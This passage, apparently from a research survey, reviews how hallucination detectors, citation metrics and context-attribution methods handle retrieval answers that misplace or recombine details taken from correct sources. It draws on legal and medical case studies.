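Trained detectors are also more dependent on familiar material. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, tested several detectors on six kinds of task. LettuceDetect scored 0.83 on question answering from RAGTruth but only 0.20 on biographies, while GPT-5-mini with a prompt scored 0.60 and 0.53. (They scored tokens and not characters, so these figures are comparable only with one another.)

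None of these scores separates misplaced details from invented ones. The closest evidence comes from a small manual check by Yamada and Arase, in which their detector missed most conflicts with the source. Across the question-answering and summary parts of the test set, it found 16% to 18% of the conflicting text, compared with 76% to 83% of the baseless text. They suggest that it misses conflicts because the source contains closely related text, which makes the wrong words look much like right ones.

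One of Yamada and Arase's examples involves two American employment laws. In the passage, the first law applies to employers with four to fifteen employees. The response attached those numbers to the second law and gave the first a threshold of "twenty or more". The human annotators marked the whole statement. Yamada and Arase discuss only "twenty", the invented number, which their detector flagged as suspicious. Although their paper is about locating errors, they don't mention that the response attached the real numbers to the wrong law.

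### Errors that the annotators missed

RAGTruth's labels are also incomplete. When other researchers re-annotated 408 of its responses, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then checked nearly all of the test set. A language model disagreed with the original labels on 1,546 responses, and two of the researchers reviewed each one and added 3,540 spans in total. The largest group of added spans (38.6%) generalized beyond the source, and the next largest (900 spans, or 25.42%) were numeric or logical inconsistencies.

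In one of these, the source reports that an illness affected "100 people", 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the response has "100 passengers and 5 crew". An annotator who looks up each number will find it in the source, close to the words "passengers" and "crew". To catch the error, the annotator has to notice that 100 was the total, or that the response implies 105 people. RAGTruth's annotators also had six responses to the same source on one page, so they may have been reading quickly.

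Not all 900 spans are in-source errors, since the category can also include numbers the model miscalculated. Because a language model chose most of what the researchers reviewed, errors it overlooked are probably still unmarked. In a spot check of 70 responses where it had agreed with the original labels, those labels were right more than 98% of the time.

LettuceDetect's recall fell from 0.52 to 0.54 on the original labels, depending on the size of the model, to 0.29 on the new ones. Its precision rose to 0.73, probably because some of its apparent false alarms were correct. Many of GPT-5's apparent false alarms may also have been correct. The method that Yu and colleagues propose checks each claim against parts of the context and then against the whole, and marks the text that a failed claim came from. It raised recall to 0.59, but its precision was only 0.40 because it often marks most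 of a sentence.

People who label whole summaries can be lenient in a similar way. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether human labels follow that rule. They had five open models judge every sentence in the summaries from four benchmarks, then scored each summary both by the strict rule and by the average of the verdicts. A summary with two of its three sentences supported scores 0 by the strict rule and 0.67 by the average. The average correlated better with the human label for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

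Some of the differences were small, and one of the two clear cases is HaluEval, whose labels mostly record which texts ChatGPT was told to get wrong. But a manual check supports the same conclusion. The researchers took summaries labelled faithful in which all five models had flagged the same sentence, and an annotator found that 61 of 78 of these sentences were unsupported. They saw the same pattern within sentences, where human labels followed the average over smaller claims. A sentence with three correct details and one misplaced detail may therefore be labelled faithful, and a detector trained on that label will learn to accept it.

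### Putting errors into correct answers

Instead of relying on annotators to find errors, researchers can insert them. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, built 74,285 examples this way from software code, the output of programming tools, research papers, README files and Wikipedia. They started with correct answers and put errors into about half of them. For each of these, a language model proposed one or two small replacements, such as a different number or name. A program then made the replacements, so the researchers knew exactly which characters were wrong.

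The program rejected an attempt if the text to be replaced appeared more than once in the answer, if the change was too large, or if the new name already appeared in the evidence. The last rule keeps real names from being labelled as invented, but it also removes the wrong-span errors in which the model swapped in another name from the same source.

Kovács and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model on these examples and two older datasets, one of them RAGTruth. The model reached a span F1 of 0.689 on the combined test set, but its scores differed widely between sources.

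| Source | How the errors arose | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|
| README files | Injected | 0.866 |
| Wikipedia | Injected | 0.817 |
| Research papers | Injected | 0.749 |
| Tool output | Injected | 0.719 |
| Code | Injected | 0.602 |
| RAGTruth | Ordinary model errors | 0.574 |

The model did worst on errors that language models had made on their own. Injected errors may follow patterns that a detector can learn, and their boundaries are exact, whereas RAGTruth's labels have gaps and disputable edges. Either way, 0.689 probably overstates how well the model would do on ordinary answers. Among the remaining mistakes on tool output, Kovács and colleagues found fluent answers with a single version number, count, filename or status copied incorrectly.

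### Describing an error instead of marking it

Some errors are hard to mark. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) describes a summary that says that on July 16, 1969, two astronauts took part in the Apollo 11 mission and landed on the Moon. According to the source, the mission launched on that date and the landing came four days later. The date is right for the launch and the landing did happen, so it isn't clear which words to mark. The error is easy to explain in a sentence, such as "The summary puts the landing on July 16, but the source puts it four days later."

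They therefore asked models to list errors in plain language and used GPT-4o to match each list against one prepared by experts. The test has 1,405 news summaries with 2,131 errors. Here too, the original human annotators had missed many errors. Of 500 summaries labelled error-free, 128 contained at least one.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the four models, with an F1 of 0.67, calculated from matched errors instead of matched characters. All four models date from 2024, so current ones may do better. Letting the models reason freely worked better on average (0.60) than making them split the summary into atomic facts first (0.55).

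Peisakhovsky and colleagues name two main difficulties. Models often reported details the summary left out as errors, although they were prompted to check only what the summary stated. They also missed statements that were true but absent from the source, apparently because these matched what the models had learned in training. When the researchers replaced such statements with false ones, the detection rate was 88.1%.

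Neither difficulty concerns in-source errors, though the researchers found that the models also missed some recombination errors. In one, the source calls a space mission groundbreaking and the summary applies the word to the research that followed. But for every model, the most common miss was true information from outside the source. This could mean the models catch most recombination errors, or just that these summaries contain few of them.

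### What a mark can and cannot show

Marks are most useful when one detail is wrong in an otherwise good answer, because a user can check that detail and an editor can correct it and keep the rest. Marks can also help a system choose between answers. *RAGTruth* tested this on pairs of answers from two weaker models, keeping an answer only if the detector had marked nothing in it. The share of answers with hallucinations fell from 52.4% to 19.3%, but for 122 of 450 inputs neither answer was free of marks.

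Marking unsupported words can expose a wrong-span error if the answer states the false pairing, as "Cars could first cross in 1931" and "100 passengers" do. A bare "1931" has no unsupported word, but LettuceDetect takes the question as input, so it could in principle learn to mark such a date. Even a perfect detector of unsupported words would mark nothing in "It opened to trains in 1931", because that statement is true.

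The recombination error "Trains stopped using the bridge in 1974. A road deck was added." is no easier to mark. A detector could mark the second sentence, but a reader who checked it against the passage would find it correct. Adding "in 1958" would fix the answer, but a detector can't mark missing words. Training a model to ignore omissions would help with the false alarms that Peisakhovsky and colleagues describe, but it could make this error even harder to catch.

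Whether detectors can learn to catch these errors depends partly on whether their training sets include them. Benchmarks that swap whole answers between documents don't include them. RAGTruth has some, in pairings like "highest 75%", but all conflicts are rare in its question-answering part. Yamada and Arase found that conflicts make up about 7% of the marked characters in that part of the test set, and the rest is baseless information. Bare answers must also be rare, since the responses to questions average 119 words. Yu and colleagues relabelled only the test set, so detectors trained on RAGTruth still learn from the original, incomplete labels.

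Kovács and colleagues' set leaves out more of these errors by design. For most sources, the prompt requires that readers can detect each error by comparing the answer with the context alone. This rules out a bare "1931", which is wrong only given the question. The prompt also asks for the smallest possible replacements, so the model can't create a false impression by putting two true sentences in a misleading order.

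Their code examples are an exception because the user's request counts as part of the evidence. An answer can be wrong because it changes the wrong field or tests the wrong condition, even though the name it uses exists in the code. This is similar to answering a question about cars with the date for trains. Kovács and colleagues list these among the hardest code errors for their detector to find.

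## Methods that trace an answer to the text it came from

Suppose a system is asked when cars could first cross Tarn Bridge and answers "1931", a date it took from the sentence "Tarn Bridge opened to trains in 1931". Flagging the date warns the user only that something may be wrong. Showing the source sentence also lets the user see that the date is for trains. Attribution methods look for such sentences. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds text that supports a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds text that caused the model to write it.

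### Support and cause

The difference between searching for support and searching for the cause matters most when a model misreads its source. No sentence in the passage supports "Cars could first cross in 1931", so a search for support should find nothing, while a search for the cause should find the sentence about trains. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) argue for tracing causes because finding the misread sentence can help someone correct the answer.

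Text can also support a statement without having caused it. A model that already knows the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a retrieved page that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. It counts a citation as faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and influenced it, which is stricter than the usual test for a faithful answer.

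In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often models answer from memory. They replaced a number or date throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that used the passages should give the false value. Across six open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of answers kept the original value, and in the four larger models 89% to 100% of those answers still had a citation. The rates depend on the false value. One model's rate rose from 4.6% when the false date was a few years off to 16.3% when it was more than a century off.

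Training a model to answer correctly doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Three search agents trained with rewards for right answers did no better than the model they started from.

### Citations that the model writes

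The simplest way to get attributions is to tell the model to cite its passages as it writes. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced the usual scores for such citations. Both rely on an NLI model to judge support:

citation recall = (statements that their cited passages together entail) / (all statements)

citation precision = (useful citations) / (all citations)

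A citation is useful if the cited passages together entail the statement and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it doesn't entail the statement by itself and the other citations together entail the statement without it.

Suppose each sentence of the Tarn Bridge passage is a separate passage, and the answer "Trains used the bridge for 43 years" cites all three. Together they entail the answer, so recall is 1. The two sentences about trains are both necessary, but the one about the road deck is irrelevant, so precision is 2/3.

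These scores measure support, and a system can improve them without giving better answers. The table shows results for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) on ambiguous factual questions. Correctness is the percentage of the expected short answers that appear in the response.

| Method | Correctness | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from five passages | 40.4 | 73.6 |
| Generate four answers, keep the one with the best citation recall | 40.2 | 84.8 |
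| Answer from memory, then add citations | 38.3 | 26.7 |

Choosing the best-cited answer raised citation recall by 11 points but did not change correctness. Answers from memory were almost as correct as the others, although their citations were much worse. The trick of returning the first two sentences of the top passage and citing that passage earned almost perfect citation scores but low correctness, because the copied sentences often left out what the question asked for.

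### How a wrong answer gets a valid citation

A wrong-span answer can get a perfect citation score in the same way. "It opened to trains in 1931", with a citation to the sentence about trains, has a recall and precision of 1 because the cited sentence supports it, even though the question asked about a different kind of traffic.

A bare "1931" can also pass with this citation, because the cited sentence contains the date. (A recombination error can pass too, as with a biography that merges two men but cites the right page for each fact.)

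Models may also attach citations by matching words. Wallat and colleagues took short phrases that Command R+, a model built for retrieval, had cited in its answers and pasted them into other documents without any supporting facts. When the same phrase came up in a new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, and 57% of the time if it was relevant but the model had not cited it before.

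When the answer states the false claim in full, as in "Cars could first cross in 1931", the citation is invalid and a good checker should reject it. To do so, the checker must notice that the passage is on the right subject but doesn't establish the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested this skill by altering real citations in court opinions and lawyers' briefs, then asking models whether the cited text supported the point. Some altered citations led to a different case, and others to the wrong page of the right case.

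The fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong-page citations in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs, even though the prompt contained just the cited page. In one example, the citation was meant to support a quoted rule about reading statements in context, but the page discussed competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and invented a supporting quotation. In about two-thirds of the misses Verma examined, the model claimed that the page expressly stated something it did not.

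A stricter prompt told the models to look for quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on topic. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning then caught 73.2% of the wrong pages in opinions, up from 59.8%, but it also rejected 19.5% of the valid citations, up from 13.1%. A few altered pages may have supported the point by chance, so the true detection rates could be slightly higher.

Entailment models can do even worse. In one test by Abbas and colleagues, 35 cited answers gave a number that was missing from the cited passage because the researchers had replaced it there. An NLI model gave these answers a higher average entailment score (0.33) than the answers that followed the passage (0.21), and its AUROC was 0.53, no better than chance. The researchers attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with their answers, which explains why such checks fail on ordinary post-rationalized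 citations. But here the passages disagreed with the answers, so the NLI model must also have compared the numbers poorly.

### Quoting before answering

A system can also make the model copy out its evidence first and then answer from the quotations. This lets a program check automatically that each quotation is real. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) uses the percentage of quotations that appear word for word in the source:

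grounding rate = 100 × (exact matches) / (all quotations)

Its own description of the measure makes clear that an exact match shows where a quotation came from, but not whether the quotation supports the point. A model could quote "Tarn Bridge opened to trains in 1931", answer "1931" and score 100%, even if that date doesn't answer the question.

Choosing the right quotation is the hard part. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) found that models identify the right document much more reliably than the exact words in it. In case studies from *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), some of the extracted evidence is about a different work and year from the ones in the question, so an answer faithful to that evidence would be wrong.

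The measured effect on correctness is mixed. When Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT short extracts from ten passages instead of the full text of five, correctness rose from 40.4 to 41.4 and citation recall fell from 73.6 to 65.3. *VeriCite* (2025) has the model write a first answer, select supporting evidence separately, check the statements from both steps with an NLI model, and then write the final answer. With Llama 3 8B, removing either the first answer or the evidence selection lowered correctness substantially. Selecting evidence therefore seems to help when added to reading the full passages, but the test doesn't show how many of the prevented errors were wrong-span errors.

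### Removing text to see what changes

Citations and quotations are more text that the model has written. A more direct way to find the cause of an answer is to remove part of the context and see whether the answer becomes less likely. The basic version, called leave-one-out, removes one sentence at a time. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the score for sentence i as:

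sᵢ = ln P(answer | whole context) − ln P(answer | context without sentence i)

The table applies this to Tarn Bridge, with invented probabilities for a model that misreads the passage. Given the whole passage, the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "1931" and 0.35 to "1958".

| Sentence removed | Probability of "1931" | Score | Probability of "1958" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened to trains, 1931 | 0.02 | 3.40 | 0.90 | −0.94 |
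| Road deck, 1958 | 0.85 | −0.35 | 0.01 | 3.56 |
| Trains stopped, 1974 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.37 | −0.06 |

The method correctly traces each date to the sentence it came from. The scores for those two sentences are nearly equal, so they don't show which date is right. The negative scores are more informative. Removing the sentence about the road deck makes the model more confident in 1931, the wrong answer, so that sentence is worth reading.

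Leave-one-out needs one run of the model for every sentence, and it struggles with repetition. If two documents both gave 1931 as the year of the first trains, removing either would change little, and both would look unimportant. *ContextCite* reduces both problems by removing many sentences at once:

1. It splits the context into sentences.
2. It removes a random selection of them and computes how likely the original answer is with what remains. It repeats this with new selections, often 32 times.
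3. It fits a simple formula that predicts the answer's likelihood from which sentences were present.
4. It uses each sentence's weight in the formula as its attribution score.

The formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d

where p is the probability of the original answer, vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if not, and wᵢ is its score. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, since usually only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Across three datasets and two models, 32 runs did at least as well as leave-one-out, attention, gradients and embedding similarity at finding the sentences whose removal changed the answer.

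Later methods mostly reduce the computation needed for removal or use it in new ways. AttriBoT (2025) speeds up leave-one-out by reusing computation and substituting smaller models. SelfCite (2025) trains a model by rewarding it for citing text that its answer depends on. ARC-JSD (2026) removes a sentence and measures how far all the model's predictions shift, not just the probability of the original answer. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model runs are needed to approximate every leave-one-out score. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) averages the effect of removing a passage over many combinations of the other passages. It finds this more accurate than leave-one-out, though leave-one-out remains reasonable when computing power is limited.

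Removing parts of the context is a poor way to tell whether an answer came from memory. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, leave-one-out told answers drawn from memory apart from those drawn from the passages with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67, and *ContextCite*, which they ran on one model, scored 0.51. Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the context worked better, averaging 0.79. This weakness should matter less for wrong-span errors, because the wrong detail usually came from the passage.

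### Comparing the source with the question

Once a method has found the source sentence, a person or another model can compare it with the question, one element at a time.

| | Question | Source of "1931" | Source of "1958" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Tarn Bridge | Tarn Bridge | Tarn Bridge, from the sentence before |
| Traffic | Cars | Trains | Road traffic, implied by the deck |
| Event | First crossing | Opening | Addition of the deck |

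The mismatch between cars and trains exposes the error. To accept 1958, the checker still has to make the small inference that a road deck carries cars. It also needs evidence that the road deck belongs to Tarn Bridge, because the source sentence doesn't mention the bridge.

Chen and colleagues' 2021 verifier merges the question and answer into one statement, then tests whether the source sentence, rewritten to stand alone, supports it. The source sentence is already known because the question-answering model takes its answer from a specific place in the document. Using the source sentence without rewriting it made the results worse. A similar verifier trained on whole passages also did worse, mainly on the two datasets closest to wrong-span errors, where the question and text mismatch in subtle ways.

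Chat models write free-form answers, so a system has to find the source sentence before it can compare the answer with it. For 2,000 questions, Cohen-Wang and colleagues traced each answer by Llama 3 8B to the sentences that most influenced it, then showed the same model only those sentences and asked whether the answer followed from them. The model's confidence in "yes" predicted correctness substantially better than when it reread the whole context. This is good evidence that tracing helps, but the test covered errors of every kind, and there seems to be no published figure for wrong-span errors alone.

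They also had the model answer again from only the most influential sentences, which improved the average F1 on both datasets. However, this could prevent the model from correcting an individual wrong-span error. If the system keeps only the sentence that produced "1931", the model no longer has the sentence with the right date on its second attempt.

Tracing can also help with some recombination errors. In "Trains stopped using the bridge in 1974. A road deck was added.", each sentence has an accurate source, so checking each one against its own source finds no error. But the source of the second sentence includes the date 1958, which the answer left out. A reader who sees both sources together can tell that the deck was added before trains stopped using the bridge.

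### Scorers that work on one dataset and fail on another

Most of these methods need an automatic scorer to decide whether a source supports a statement. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026), an audit at Amazon Web Services, tested whether one scorer works everywhere. It compared eight: word overlap, two embedding models, a blend of words and embeddings, BERTScore (which matches embeddings word by word), two NLI models and MiniCheck. People had labelled whether the cited evidence supported each generated sentence. The table gives AUROCs for four of the scorers on five datasets.

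| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | NLI model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch (search engines) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA (experts' questions) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

One NLI model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA but close to chance on LFQA, where BERTScore was best. Long answers alone can't explain the drop, because the same model was also the best on HAGRID. LFQA's evidence is much longer, but letting the model read twice as much text didn't help. The other NLI model reached 0.72 on LFQA, so the failure is specific to the first model rather than a general problem with entailment checking.

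A scorer's past results are also a poor guide to how it will do on a new dataset. When the researchers chose the scorer with the best average on three datasets and used it on a fourth, its AUROC was on average 0.17 below that of the best scorer there. MiniCheck was the safest single choice, with an average shortfall of 0.04. Claude Opus 4.8, used as a judge, scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four main datasets but cost about a hundred times as much. Ding and colleagues advise operators to test scorers on labelled examples from their own data.

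Another test measured how well a scorer separates the right passages from similar ones. For each sentence of a reference answer, the scorer ranked the passages retrieved for that question against five passages from other questions, chosen because they shared the most words with the sentence. Ranking one of those five first counted as an error.

| Scorer | Fooled |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | 6.6% |
| Word overlap | 22.5% |
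| NLI model | 41.5% |

This test measures where a sentence came from, not whether it is right. It also favours embeddings, because the misleading passages came from other questions and were probably on other topics. Two sentences about the same bridge would be much harder to separate. The NLI model did badly partly because the reference answers often combine several passages, so no single passage entails the sentence. (The researchers ran it on a smaller sample, where it was still far behind the other two.)

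### Tracing errors through research agents

Tracing is harder when text passes through several models before it reaches the user. In a deep-research system, some agents search the web, others turn the results into notes, and an agent called the orchestrator writes a long report with citations. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a way to find the agent that introduced each error. For a report sentence that its citations don't support, the method compares the sentence with what the orchestrator received and looks for four kinds of error:

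- Hallucination: the input does not fully support the sentence.
- Uncited input reliance: the input supports the sentence, but only through material that had no citation.
- Uncited output: the agent had cited evidence but wrote no citation.
- Insufficient citations: the agent left out some of the citations that the sentence needs.

If the orchestrator made none of these errors, the method runs the same test on the agent that wrote the supporting text. It keeps working backward this way until it finds an error or reaches a source document. The table shows the results for three open-source systems on 20 research tasks.

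| System | Citation recall | Errors that began at the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Most errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent were therefore lost or incomplete citations, not false content. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often attributed invented statistics to real sources.

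Agents that combined documents made mistakes far more often than those that handled one at a time. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the extracts from single documents had a problem, compared with 62.0% of sentences in summaries of several search results and 70.8% of sentences in the researchers' notes. Some of this gap may come from the models, since AI-Q uses a small model to write the notes.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. Replacing the notes with extracts from the original sources raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7%, and telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised it to 69.6%. Citation precision also rose, and report quality hardly changed. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so the true gains could be much smaller or larger than five points.

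The judging model, GPT-5 mini, agreed with human annotators on only 38 of 50 sentences. The method also checks each sentence against its evidence but not against the user's request, so a true, well-cited sentence that answers a different question would pass every step.

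## What these errors mean for trust in retrieval systems

Suppose a retrieval system gives 100 answers, of which 85 are right, 6 are fabrications and 9 are in-source errors. A detector blocks 90% of the fabrications, 10% of the in-source errors and 5% of the right answers.

| | Before the detector | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 85 | 4.25 | 80.75 |
| Fabrications | 6 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
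| In-source errors | 9 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Total | 100 | 10.55 | 89.45 |

Users now see 8.7 wrong answers among 89.45, so the error rate has fallen from 15% to about 9.7%. The share of errors that are in-source has risen from 60% before the check to about 93% after it. The detector has also blocked more than four right answers, about 40% of everything it blocked.

The same calculation works for any mix of answers:

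error rate among passed answers = (F(1 − a) + S(1 − b)) / (F(1 − a) + S(1 − b) + R(1 − e))

When the detector blocks 90% of fabrications and 10% of in-source errors (wrong answers built from correct source material), 9.7% of the answers it lets through are wrong. Blocking all the fabrications would lower that error rate only to 9.1%. Blocking half of the in-source errors instead would lower it to 5.9%.

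These inputs are invented, and b is the hardest to estimate. Yamada and Arase's detector found only 16% to 18% of the text that conflicted with its source, while Khairy and colleagues' judge caught 93 of 95 statements given to the wrong speaker. If b were that high and the other inputs stayed the same, only about 1% of the passed answers would be wrong. But that judge was looking for errors it had inserted itself, and few operators know b for their own documents.

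### What a published score certifies

A company that tested this detector only on invented details could truthfully advertise that it catches 90% of hallucinations. On the mix of errors above, it catches 6.3 of 15, or 42%.

A faithfulness score for the answering system can mislead in a similar way. If a checker accepts every right answer and every in-source error as supported, the system scores 94% although only 85% of its answers are right. The score is even less informative after filtering, because only answers that passed the detector reach the user, so the detector's pass rate for those answers is always 100%.

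A faithfulness score shows that a particular checker, at a particular threshold, found support in the retrieved text for a certain share of claims. That is useful evidence that the system is drawing on its documents rather than inventing things. It doesn't establish that the documents are accurate and current, that each detail answers the question, or that the claims together give a true picture. A buyer who wants to know how many answers are wrong needs the error rate among answers that pass the check, measured on questions like their own.

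Marketing claims can be even narrower. LexisNexis promised lawyers "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which is true if it means only that each link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out in *Hallucination-Free?* that a tool would meet that standard even if it cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

### What readers do with citations

Citations seem to raise trust whether or not they are relevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online and had each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some groups saw links that a web search had returned for the answer, and others saw links taken at random from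 earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations increased trust more. Participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and more than half of those who saw citations never checked any.

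Trust was lower when people checked citations. Participants gave answers with random citations an average rating of 7.55 when they checked them, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference small enough to be chance. Participants chose whether to check, so the ratings may have been lower because doubtful people check more, not because checking creates doubt. Checking also meant only moving the mouse over a citation number to see a web address. The experiment, which ran in March 2024, did not measure whether the answers were right or whether anyone noticed an error.

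A check of that kind can expose some fabrications but almost no in-source errors. Suppose a system is asked when cars could first cross Tarn Bridge, and it answers "1931" and cites a page about the bridge. The reader can confirm that the link works, that the page is about the right bridge and that it contains the date 1931, and each of these checks makes the wrong answer look more reliable. To find the error, the reader has to check what happened in 1931, which is when the bridge opened to trains. Even that check can miss a recombination error unless the reader also compares the sources.

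### Misread cases in legal research

Lawyers need their sources to support the claims they cite them for, and checking this takes expertise. Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial tools between March and May 2024 and graded the responses by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on a third. GPT-4, answering without retrieval, hallucinated more often than all three.

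These rates include fabrications and failed searches as well as in-source errors. The researchers also judged what contributed to each hallucination, allowing more than one cause. Faulty reasoning about the retrieved text contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, 49% of Practical Law's and 28% of Lexis's. Poor retrieval was the most common cause for Lexis, at 47%. Westlaw often retrieved helpful documents and then misread them, as in the first two of these examples.

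| Tool | What the response says | What the cited case shows |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw | A court recognized players' intellectual property rights in the game *Second Life*. | The court was describing an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game. |
| Westlaw | An appeals court case recognized a federal statute as unconstitutional. | The defendant argued that it was, and the court rejected the argument. |
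| Lexis+ AI | A new Missouri law makes unauthorized camping on state land a misdemeanor. | The court struck that law down. |
| Lexis+ AI | A limited search of a car for identity papers is reasonable under a case called *Arturo D.* | The cited case overturned *Arturo D.* |

The *Second Life* response is a wrong-span error because it attributes one party's statement to another. The camping response repeats what the opinion reports about the law but leaves out how the case ended. A checker that looked for a matching passage in the opinion could find one for either response.

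Another response credited a real case to a fictional judge. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI named *Luther v. Locke*, but a Judge Brinkema wrote that opinion. The response also mentioned an appeal from a decision by a third judge, Ellis, which a reader could take to mean that Ellis had written the opinion. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the search matched Wilgarten's first name to the surname of the plaintiff, William Luther. A lawyer who only looked up the citation would have found a real case.

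The questions were deliberately hard, so the rates don't show how often lawyers meet such errors in everyday use. LLRX notes that Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had found a lower rate. *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (Legal Tech Monitor, 2025) reports that both specialist and general models can now match or exceed human lawyers' accuracy on legal research questions. That is an advance, but an overall accuracy figure doesn't show which kinds of error remain.

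Newer tools can still contribute to serious mistakes when nobody checks their output carefully. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer appointed to a criminal appeal had a staff member draft the briefs with Westlaw's CoCounsel. Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs* reports that he did not sufficiently review the drafts, and that his main brief contained inaccurate quotations and misrepresented earlier courts' holdings. The court removed him from the case and denied him payment for the appeal, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

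The authorities he cited were real, but the court held that this did not excuse him. A text search can catch an inaccurate quotation, but someone has to read the case to catch a misrepresented holding.

### Shifted thresholds and near misses in medicine

In medical guidelines, a small change to a number or a patient group can reverse the advice. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, studied a system that writes an answer, splits it into claims, checks each claim against retrieved guideline passages and rewrites the ones that fail. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked them. They tested the system on 160 questions, with four ways of searching the guidelines and three runs of each.

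GPT-5.4 wrote its first answers from memory, so their errors are not strictly in-source errors, but they look much like them. Of 59 distinct errors that a doctor confirmed, 42% were wrong numbers such as shifted cut-offs, 24% were changes to the strength or logic of a recommendation, and 10% were correct statements applied to too many or too few patients. Only 10% were citations to part of a guideline for something it did not contain.

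The checker raised many false alarms. Only 44.7% to 50.6% of the claims it rejected were real errors, depending on the search method. Most of the rest were consistent with the guidelines, and some were correct according to another source or an older edition. These figures don't measure how many errors the checker missed. False alarms did harm because the system rewrote whatever the checker rejected. Rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 real errors that the checker was still flagging in the final answers.

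Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a real error, but that figure covers only errors the checker was still flagging. To estimate what the checker had missed, a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five wrong, all of them slight distortions of real guidance. One gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, and another upgraded a recommendation to the strongest class.

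The researchers adjusted for how they had chosen the 100 claims and estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (plausible range 0.7% to 6.7%). That would be about 452 of the 14,274 claims accepted over 1,920 runs, or roughly one wrong claim for every four runs. The 1.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a doctor using the system would read something false.

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that retrieves guideline passages and answers from them, entirely offline on an Android device. The assistant is a research prototype that no clinic has used yet. Ren chose its language model, Gemma 4 E4B, largely for faithfulness. When the model was given passages already known to be relevant, a faithfulness detector found that it contradicted them or added unsupported claims in 3.3% of 2,989 answers. The true rate is probably higher, since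 the detector misses some failures.

Faithfulness did not make the answers complete or safe. On 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya, where the system did its own search, the answers conveyed only 28% of the facts experts considered important. A judging model rated 15.7% of the answers potentially harmful. The questions and passages differed between the two tests, so the gap can't be attributed to misreading alone.

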